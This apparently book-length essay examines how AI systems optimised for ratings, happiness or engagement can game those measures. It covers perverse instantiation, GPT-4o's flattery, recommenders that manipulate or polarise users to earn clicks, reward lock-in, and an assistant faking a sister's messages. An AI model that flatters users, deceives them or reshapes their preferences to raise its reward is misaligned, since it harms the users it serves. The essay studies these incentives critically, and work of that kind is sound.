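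Even a clear-headed refusal would only show what people want, and people often want things that aren't good for them. A mother may give up her own happiness for her child's, and we call this a sacrifice because what she wants differs from what benefits her. A hedonist can therefore accept that we care about truth and achievement but deny that they make our own lives better.

Hedonists can also explain why we care about having true beliefs. In ordinary life, false beliefs tend to end in misery. A deceived husband, for example, finds out or makes plans that fail. People who value the truth are usually happier in the long run, so it would be surprising if we could set this attitude aside for a thought experiment in which the truth has no consequences.

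The hedonist can then ask the critic how one life could be better than another for the person who lives it if the two feel exactly alike at every moment from birth to death. The critic has to point to a fact that never affects that person's experience and whose absence she would not notice.

A reply to this should avoid the experience machine, with its tanks and breakdowns. Suppose Joan's sister has stopped writing, and the assistant makes up affectionate messages in her name. Joan is delighted every evening and never finds out. On the hedonist view, this part of her life goes as well for her as if her sister loved her. Many people find that very hard to believe, and the reason can't be that they dislike giving up a familiar life for a strange one. A hedonist can answer that we are still imagining how Joan would feel if she knew. Both positions seem tenable, and neither side has a decisive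 argument against the other.

In practice they disagree less than one might expect. A hedonist has good reason to object to an assistant that raises Joan's happiness score without making her happier, or that makes her happy tonight but less happy next year. The hedonist would also expect most real-life deceptions to be discovered. And she can fairly warn that a company that overrules people's feelings because it claims to know what is good for them may do more damage than one that treats those feelings as final.

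### Machines told to make people happy

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use that recognition as the source of reward for more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected with his example of the tiny molecular smiley faces. According to Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Hibbard and others replied that nothing so foolish could count as intelligent. They argued that such a powerful machine would surely recognise faces better than we do, and no human mistakes a tiny smiley for a happy person.

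Hibbard's point about recognition has held up well, because present-day models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a person smiling. But Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a machine that can tell them apart, because it could still make smileys if it were rewarded for them. Hibbard could answer that an excellent recogniser would give no reward for smileys, but that would still leave the machine free to act on real faces.

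Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) develops this idea under the name "perverse instantiation". Told to make people smile, an imagined machine paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the instruction forbids interfering with the muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Told to make people happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Each new wording rules out one shortcut, and the machine takes another that is closer to the feeling itself. A hedonist might accept the last result if the pleasure were real and lasting. For Nozick, it would be the experience machine imposed on people without their consent.

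Heylighen doubts that language models would behave like this, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. Any current chatbot can explain why a forced grin isn't happiness, which supports his view. But training on users' ratings made GPT-4o flatter people, even though it could presumably have explained what was wrong with flattery. A model can understand well-being, and its later training can still fail to reward it for acting on that understanding. Heylighen does regard badly specified criteria as a real problem in AI.

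### Trials of chatbots and well-being

Existing chatbots can only talk to people, and researchers have begun to test whether the ones that appeal to users also bring them lasting benefits. The trials so far provide better evidence about small effects over a month than about large ones over years.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They registered their main questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

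People spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who spent equal time, those using either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those using text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. However, this comparison adjusts for time spent, which the voices themselves increased, so the random assignment doesn't rule out other causes of the difference.

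On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could account for both changes. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after allowing for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer use made them lonelier.

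Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested warmth more directly in a larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and shared personal details, while the coldest stayed formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also chose at random whether each person discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

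The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. All but the last two rows use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (no clear difference) |
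| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.04 (no clear difference) |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm of warmth over this period was probably very small. People felt slightly better just after talking with a warm version, but that effect shrank over the weeks. On this evidence, warmth increased liking but had little or no effect on well-being.

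People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in a separate trial of 1,506 adults who had talked with it only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have deprived people of a benefit rather than harmed them directly, though they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

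The participants came from the general population and spent a few minutes a day with the chatbot, so the averages could hide serious effects on a few vulnerable people or on heavy users. The health measures are also self-reports, so they too depend on how people turn their experience into answers. Questions about symptoms of anxiety or depression probably leave less room for a shifting standard than one question about happiness, but they still leave some.

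In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They also preferred a moderately warm version to the warmest. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway in warmth from the unaltered model to that preferred version.

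A company that compared chatbots after a single session would therefore overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight heavily after withdrawing its GPT-4o update, would be a better guide, but after a month users would still be more satisfied with the warm versions, even though these had done them no more good. Participants also grew sadder each week about conversations ending, even as they felt less understood. Greater interest in future AI companionship appeared only after a month of conversations, and a single conversation had no detectable effect.

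## How changing what people want makes their choices easier to satisfy

A company can also stop asking people what they think or feel and instead infer what they want from what they do, an approach called revealed preference. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 as a way to study consumers without making claims about their minds. It appeals to a company whose ratings and surveys have been misleading, because a choice usually takes some time or money, and people have little reason to fake it.

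The approach depends on a rule of consistency. If Joan takes A when she could have had B, she should not later take B when she could have had A. Suppose that in March she sees adverts for a part-time bookkeeping job and a full-time call-centre job, and opens the first. In May she sees both again and opens the second. No fixed preference fits both choices. She may have found out what bookkeepers earn or fallen behind with the rent, or the assistant may have spent April telling her that bookkeeping is a dying trade. The company's record of what she opened is the same in all three cases.

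Economists mostly dealt with this problem by assuming that tastes stay the same. Carroll and colleagues quote George Stigler and Gary Becker's 1977 claim that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". The assumption is sensible for explaining markets, because economists explain very little if they can invoke a new taste whenever a prediction fails. But it is a bad assumption for a company that trains a system to raise the number of adverts Joan opens and lets the same system talk to her every day. If the system changed her tastes in April, the company will count her choice in May as a success.

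### Easier to satisfy or easier to predict

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks can do better by changing its users than by learning to show them what they like. He reasoned that if users become more predictable, the system can more reliably offer them something they will click on.

Bookkeeping jobs are scarce in Joan's town, but her assistant has hundreds of adverts for call centres. It can raise its reward either by searching harder for bookkeeping jobs or by leading her to want the call centre jobs it already has adverts for.

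Predictability can raise a score even if nobody ends up more satisfied. Suppose a news site judges its software by how often it correctly predicts what visitors will click. Half the visitors follow one topic, and the software is right about them 90 per cent of the time. The other half read widely, and it is right about them 60 per cent of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If the second group narrow their interests, or get bored and leave, accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although the software is no better at predicting either kind of reader.

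Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are especially predictable, so a system rewarded for clicks could gain by making views more extreme. His claim about predictability may be false or hold only on some platforms, but the general argument doesn't depend on it. If some tastes are easier to serve than others, and recommendations can move people towards them, the system can gain by doing so. Where moderates are the easiest to serve, it would gain by making people more moderate.

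### A reward function that changes

Carroll and colleagues make this argument precise by extending the standard model of a learning system, the Markov decision process. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
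- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best method available then would infer about how she evaluates events. It therefore includes her moods and mistakes as well as her considered preferences. They doubt that any method could remove the moods and mistakes and recover one true reward function.

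The model gives each cognitive state its own reward function, so it can represent how Joan in March scores something that would happen to her in May, after she has changed. A simpler model would keep a single reward function and treat her frame of mind as one more fact about the world. That model is most naturally read as assuming that only her current score counts at any moment, whereas the larger model leaves open which of her scores should count.

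A recommender trained on clicks comes close to this default, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. Over H steps, it maximises what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(H−1)(s(H−1), a(H−1), s(H)).

The system's actions affect both the subscripts on R and the events in the brackets. The way a user's preferences respond to recommendations is another regularity in the system's environment, and learning that regularity can help it maximise U.

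### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his original frame of mind.

The original Bob gives −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory and +10 to being left alone. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he gives +100 to being shown one and −100 to being left alone. The first exposure therefore scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores +100. The table compares the totals.

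| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories | The same exposures, all scored by the original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Influencing Bob comes out ahead in total reward from the third step, and the lead then grows by 90 points per step. The original Bob rejects all of these exposures, including those after his conversion, but the real-time reward counts his judgment only on the first.

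The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If the original Bob hated the first exposure ten times as much and gave it −1,000, influencing him would still be worthwhile from the thirteenth step. He could protect himself only by exaggerating his dislike in proportion to how long the system will run. The conspiracy theorist could then exaggerate in return, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

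A more serious objection is that if Bob really has 800 points of satisfaction as a conspiracy theorist and only 100 otherwise, the system may have made him better off. This assumes that satisfaction can be added up over time, and that a point counts the same whether or not Bob is a conspiracy theorist. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate rules for the separate question of which version of Bob should have the final say.

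One of their lesser-known examples is harder to defend, because in it the person's two frames of mind agree. In her usual state, she gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Either way, she would rather be left alone, by 5 points. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50. Influencing her nine times and leaving her alone on the last step earns

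0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

So the system influences her, although she objects in both states of mind. It gains because she now gives everything 20 more points, as Russell's argument predicts for someone who has become easier to satisfy. A similar shift in standards can raise a happiness score, but here the system gains from the shift at every step.

### A theorem about influence that lasts

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that such cases are not isolated. It covers any finite setting in which the following conditions hold:

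- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in one of them.
- Nothing happens by chance.
- She changes only if the system takes a particular action at a point it is able to reach.
- Once changed, she cannot change back.

If the average real-time reward per step that the system could earn in the long run after changing her is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average it could earn without ever changing her, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence. They define influence by comparison with the inaction baseline, which is how her preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, so their definition also covers changes that are side effects.

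The proof relies on the fact that changing the person loses the system a fixed amount, while the higher average afterwards adds a little more at every step. The total gain eventually exceeds the loss. Suppose Joan currently opens four adverts a week. The assistant could spend two weeks promoting call centres, during which she opens none, and she would then open five a week permanently. After n weeks the totals are 4n without influence and 5(n − 2) with it, so the total with influence is higher after week ten. If the lasting gain were only a tenth of an advert a week, it would be higher after week 82.

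How far this applies to real people depends largely on the last of the four conditions. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, and influencing him is worthwhile only because the system can keep doing it. The relationship must also last long enough, and Joan may well find a job and stop reading job adverts before week 82. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a real training process might never find. How far ahead a system plans matters too, though planning less far ahead does not remove every incentive to influence people.

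### Experiments with simulated users

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups used simulated recommenders to study whether learning systems do find such policies. These systems are far simpler than present-day ones, so the results are useful mainly for showing how the problem can arise.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the data they will later receive. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learning system if, with enough capacity and training, the system would come to show that behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

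Krueger and colleagues' first experiments were very small. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its score at the present step, so it should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. They then ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a method called population-based training. Under this method, learners often cooperated. Each was still set to maximise only its present score, but the selection process favoured learners whose earlier choices had raised their later scores.

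Cooperation is harmless, but the same mechanism, which worked without any change to the reward, would favour giving up some clicks today to have a more easily pleased user tomorrow. A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever has the most engagement after a month is also selecting on delayed effects, even if it trained each version to look only at the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study such a company, but their result is a reason to examine the whole development process, not only the reward function.

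They also simulated a news site. Showing one type of user an article at the top of the page made users of that type more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Across 20 matched trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above about 60 per cent accuracy, so weaker learners did not seem able to exploit their influence on users.

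The researchers had programmed the simulated users' preferences to change, so some change was certain. They tested whether a different training method would increase it.

Two later studies looked at recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to plan for long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three co-authors trained a model to predict how simulated users' preferences would respond to a new recommender. They compared the predicted shifts with how those preferences would have developed naturally. A company could use this comparison to detect unwanted shifts before releasing a system, provided that the predictions also held for real people.

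Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans called the problem "user tampering". In their simulation of political recommendations, a standard trial-and-error learner consistently polarised simulated users with its early suggestions, then earned clicks more reliably by recommending material that suited their new views. This is close to what Russell had described. The users were again artificial, so the study shows only that a learner can discover this strategy if people respond as the simulation assumes.

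### Audits and experiments with real users

In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, now X. They asked users about posts chosen by the site's engagement-based ranking and about the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose, which also made them feel worse about their political opponents.

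This is good evidence that people's clicks and stated wishes diverge, at least over politics, but it isn't evidence that the ranking changed anyone's wishes. People have always slowed down to look at accidents without wanting more of them, and a system can exploit that tendency without altering it.

Experiments on whether recommendations change attitudes have mostly found small effects. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. After three months, they were spending much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other side had not detectably changed. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) used their own site for the study to show nearly 9,000 people real YouTube videos, and found that tilting the recommendations towards one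 side of an issue had little effect on people's opinions.

These results are evidence against the more dramatic claims about recommenders, but they leave much unsettled. One experiment was short, and the other began with people who had used ranked feeds for years, so the feeds might already have influenced them. Both measured political opinions, which people hold fairly firmly and which a recommender has no particular incentive to change. A system rewarded for viewing time might gain more by giving someone a taste for ten-second videos, which neither experiment was designed to detect.

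Unlike a list of videos, a chatbot can also argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasively current models argue, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, which went up to £1,000 for everyone except the randomly chosen workers.

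| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's further lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' lead over the debaters in persuasion seems to come largely from quantity. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell whether their partner was making false claims. An assistant short of arguments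 would therefore not need good ones, and a language model can produce plausible claims very easily.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who had talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more.

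Most of these effects wore off. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

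On this evidence, people are more like Bob, who recovers when left alone, than the person in Theorem 1, who never changes back. A single conversation has only a small lasting effect, but an assistant can talk with the same person many times. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI. Their experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect, or whether people learn to discount them.

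### From an incentive to an effect at scale

The researchers told these AI systems to persuade people, so the experiments show that the systems can do it. They don't show that a system trained to raise Joan's use of an app would persuade her of anything or choose to change what she wants. Changing someone's view of a policy also differs from making that person easier to satisfy, and the AI that won over opponents of a proposal gained nothing from their later choices.

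In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to shift people's preferences towards those that are easier to satisfy is very probably *present* in systems that people use. Developers reward these systems for engagement, some tastes are easier to serve than others, and people's tastes respond at least somewhat to what they see. The simulations show that some training methods can *reveal* such an incentive to a system. None of these studies establishes that a deployed system has *pursued* it on a large scale.

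A system may have an incentive to change what people want and still not pursue it. The effect of one recommendation on someone's tastes next year is tiny and noisy, so the training signal may be too weak to learn from. Making better recommendations may be an easier way to earn clicks than changing tastes. Carroll and colleagues also note that most deployed recommenders optimise for immediate engagement, although some include long-term measures.

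Some of these obstacles may shrink as assistants get to know individual users. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on everyone's averaged preferences serves minorities badly, and that models should learn continuously from each person's ratings, corrections and engagement. An assistant that did this could notice that Joan has learned some bookkeeping and no longer needs the basic terms explained. It would also be continuously learning from choices it had influenced, and using what it learned in ways that influence her later choices.

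Gârbacea recognises that personalised models could manipulate people or lock them into their present values, but considers these risks manageable if every model must keep to common safety limits. She says the key difficulty in continuous learning is telling stable preferences from passing noise. But stability is a poor test when the system helps to produce it, since Bob's taste for conspiracy theories is stable as long as the system keeps showing them to him.

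## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

In March Joan wanted to be a bookkeeper, and by May she wanted to work in a call centre. Anyone who says that the assistant has led her away from what she values is judging by her preferences in March. Joan might disagree in May, and she could be right, because people do learn things in two months. Asking for her considered judgement doesn't determine which preference should count, since she could think hard in both months and reach different conclusions.

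Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could get into. They compare eight rules for deciding which of the person's scores a system should try to raise. Each rule either rewards some influence that people would object to or forbids so much that the system can hardly help anyone.

### Three people and eight rules

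One of their test cases is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Another is Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and scrolling through her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Her ratings of these two options are exactly the same as Bob's ratings in his case. When tired, she gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone, even for times when she is tired.

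The third case, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about a man called Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He has never pursued it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and give −10 to every further step of that life.

The table gives the assistant's best policy under each rule if it plans several steps ahead. It begins with the original Bob, the tired Diana and the Derek who has not started writing.

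| Rule | Who scores each step | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
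| Myopic | The person at that step, and the system looks only one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged | One version of the person, whom the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every possible version, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Bob and Diana share a column because no rule based only on the numbers can distinguish them. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch, though some would call nudging her paternalistic.

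The real-time rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. The rule protects Derek, since every miserable day as a poet would count against the assistant, but it does not protect Bob, who enjoys what the system gives him once it has converted him.

Under the final rule, the person looks back and scores the whole period. People often understand their lives better afterwards, and Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary RLHF, in which raters judge a reply after reading it. But earlier versions of the person have no say. The system would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because the converted Bob gives that step 100 and the original Bob would have given 10 to being left alone. In Derek's case, the assistant keeps him writing poems until the last step and then lets him stop. He then longs for a poet's life again, so he gives a high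 score to years that he hated at the time.

Designers could instead use the inaction baseline and score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. If those preferences might have gone several ways, the natural-shift rule averages over them:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The rule leaves room for people to grow. But Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet if left to himself, so the assistant pushes him to become one. The assistant also gets no credit under the rule for helping someone become wiser than they would have become alone.

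The constrained rule keeps the real-time scores but forbids any policy that changes how the person's preferences develop. It rules out manipulation, but would also rule out most teaching. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing.

The myopic rule instead assumes that a system which ignores the future has no reason to shape anyone's future preferences. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned later, and a system that looked further ahead would have avoided it. Derek's assistant makes a similar mistake because the present Derek gives the step into poetry a high score.

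If the designers know which version of a person to trust, they can apply the privileged rule, which uses that version's scores throughout. The rule can treat Bob and Diana differently, because the designers can pick the original Bob and the energetic Diana. However, it doesn't help them pick, and it doesn't keep the person in the state they picked. For example, if they trust the ambitious Derek, the assistant will turn him into someone who hates his life.

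The unambiguously desirable rule avoids picking by giving every version a veto. A policy π passes only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the total score that a person in state θ would expect from it. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that either is better than staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either. Such agreement is rare, and the veto extends to people who need never exist. A Bob who would come into being only if the system converted him could block help that the actual Bob wants.

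Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people can help a friend whose wishes change even if they have no theory of which wishes should count. They suggest aiming for trade-offs that people find acceptable, since there may be no correct answer.

### Lock-in

The initial rule scores everything by what the person wanted at the start. It seems safe because the system apparently gains nothing by changing her preferences. One version of RLHF comes close to this rule, in which developers learn a reward model once and then optimise against it over long conversations.

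A system that learns a person's preferences at one time may keep the person from changing them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a term adapted from "value lock-in", the fear that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It will keep encouraging them, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Or suppose a system learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. If he loses interest, the system will work to bring him back, whatever he now says. Asking Bob about his preferences again from time to time may not free him, because while he is locked in he will ask for more of the same.

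A system can also lock someone into her existing preferences by keeping her from trying new things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy whatever task she does. A robot partner that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from putting even one onion in a pot, because she might come to like it. Joan's assistant could do the same by showing her only jobs like the ones she had before.

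But people sometimes ask for lock-in. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Whether the assistant should obey depends on how much authority her earlier self has over her later one, a question philosophers have long discussed.

### Past selves and future selves

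In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she could reasonably regard her promise as made to the young man, and the older man as unable to release her from it.

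The earlier wish seems to have authority here, but it seems to have none in Parfit's example of the poet. A man's strongest wish when he was young was to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He no longer cares, and few people would say that he has any reason to write poems for the sake of his younger self.

Parfit used such cases against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to all her past, present and future desires. If that were right, the man's old desire should still count. The fact that he no longer has it doesn't seem enough to rule it out, since most people think his future desires matter, and he doesn't have those yet either. The nobleman's wish may differ from the poet's because it rested on a moral ideal and concerned other people, who would lose the land. On this view Alice's case lies in between, since her health matters to her later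 self as well, whether or not she feels like thinking about it.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person facing a decision that will change her should compromise between her past, present and future selves by taking a weighted average of the values they give each outcome. Suppose, with invented scores, that Derek's present self gives 9 to a poet's life and the poet he would become gives it 1. If he stays as he is, his present and future selves both give that life 4. With weight w on his present self and 1 − w on his future self, becoming a poet scores 1 + 8w and staying scores 4, so he should become a poet if w is above 0.375.

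Pettigrew allows people much freedom in setting the weights, which is reasonable when they decide for themselves but less helpful to a company that has to set them for its users. The average also assumes that a point is worth the same to both Dereks. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at each decision, they may abandon every plan halfway. Most seriously, an assistant can decide which future selves come to exist, so someone has to say whether a self that the assistant produced by deceiving Joan deserves any weight.

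In later work on nudging, Pettigrew suggested that a nudge is acceptable if the person judges it beneficial both before and after. This improves on L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's proposal, which requires only that she be better off by her own later judgement, because a skilled manipulator could arrange that judgement. The drawback of Pettigrew's test is that it forbids nudging the tired Diana.

### Preferences adapted to constraint

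An assistant can change what Joan wants by limiting what she can have, without arguing with her. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference formed this way an adaptive preference. He objected to measuring a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what it offers.

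Elster accepted some preferences that change with circumstances. Someone who prefers the town after living in both a town and a village has learned something she will not forget if she moves back to the village. Someone else may deliberately give up a hopeless ambition and cultivate a better one. But the fox who decides that grapes are sour because he can't reach them changes his preference without choosing to or noticing, and it would probably change back if he could reach them.

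Suppose the assistant shows Joan only call-centre adverts throughout April, and she comes to feel that bookkeeping would have bored her. Her clicks then reflect a real preference, and her happiness score may even rise because she has stopped missing what she can't have. Elster's fable suggests testing this preference by showing her some bookkeeping jobs that she could really get.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes an Indian woman called Jayamma who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Men there earned more, and only men could be promoted. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum concluded that satisfied preferences are a poor guide to justice. She proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, whether or not they ask for them, such as being healthy, being safe from violence and planning their own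 lives.

A list of this kind gives a company a standard that its assistant can't shift by talking to Joan. The drawback is that somebody other than Joan has to write it. Nussbaum tried to reduce this problem by listing opportunities, which people remain free to turn down. Donald Bruckner has defended many adaptive preferences as rational. He thinks a person has good reason to act on a preference if she looks at how it came about and still approves of it. For example, a man who comes to love chess after losing the use of his legs need not be fooling himself.

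Adaptation is also a problem for the natural-shift rule. Without an assistant, months of rejection letters might lower Joan's hopes further than any software would, so the inaction baseline isn't necessarily good for her.

### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps none of the actual Joans should set the standard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who understands what Fred is after will give him box B.

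This is a version of the privileged rule applied to one person, with an idealised self as the judge. It handles false beliefs well. If the assistant falsely told Joan that bookkeeping was a dying trade, a better-informed Joan would discount the preference she formed on hearing it.

Idealisation does less well where ignorance isn't the problem. Derek already accepts that poetry may not make him happy, and he wants it anyway. The idealisation must also stop somewhere. A Joan who had read everything and never felt tired might be so unlike the actual Joan that her wishes would be no guide to what the actual Joan needs. There may also be several such Joans, depending on what she learned first and whom she talked to. Yudkowsky anticipated some of this, and wanted the system to act only where the extrapolated wishes agree.

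A company cannot ask the idealised Joan what she wants, so it would have to predict her wishes. The prediction would be another measure M, and an optimiser could exploit its errors. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for explaining what is wrong with a particular preference, such as one based on a lie, than as a training target.

### Judging how the preference changed

All these proposals are attempts to identify who should judge a change in preferences. In her 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the philosopher Nora Ammann instead asks whether the change was legitimate. She argues that values are malleable, and that AI systems should neither change them illegitimately nor prevent people from changing them legitimately. Lock-in prevents such legitimate changes.

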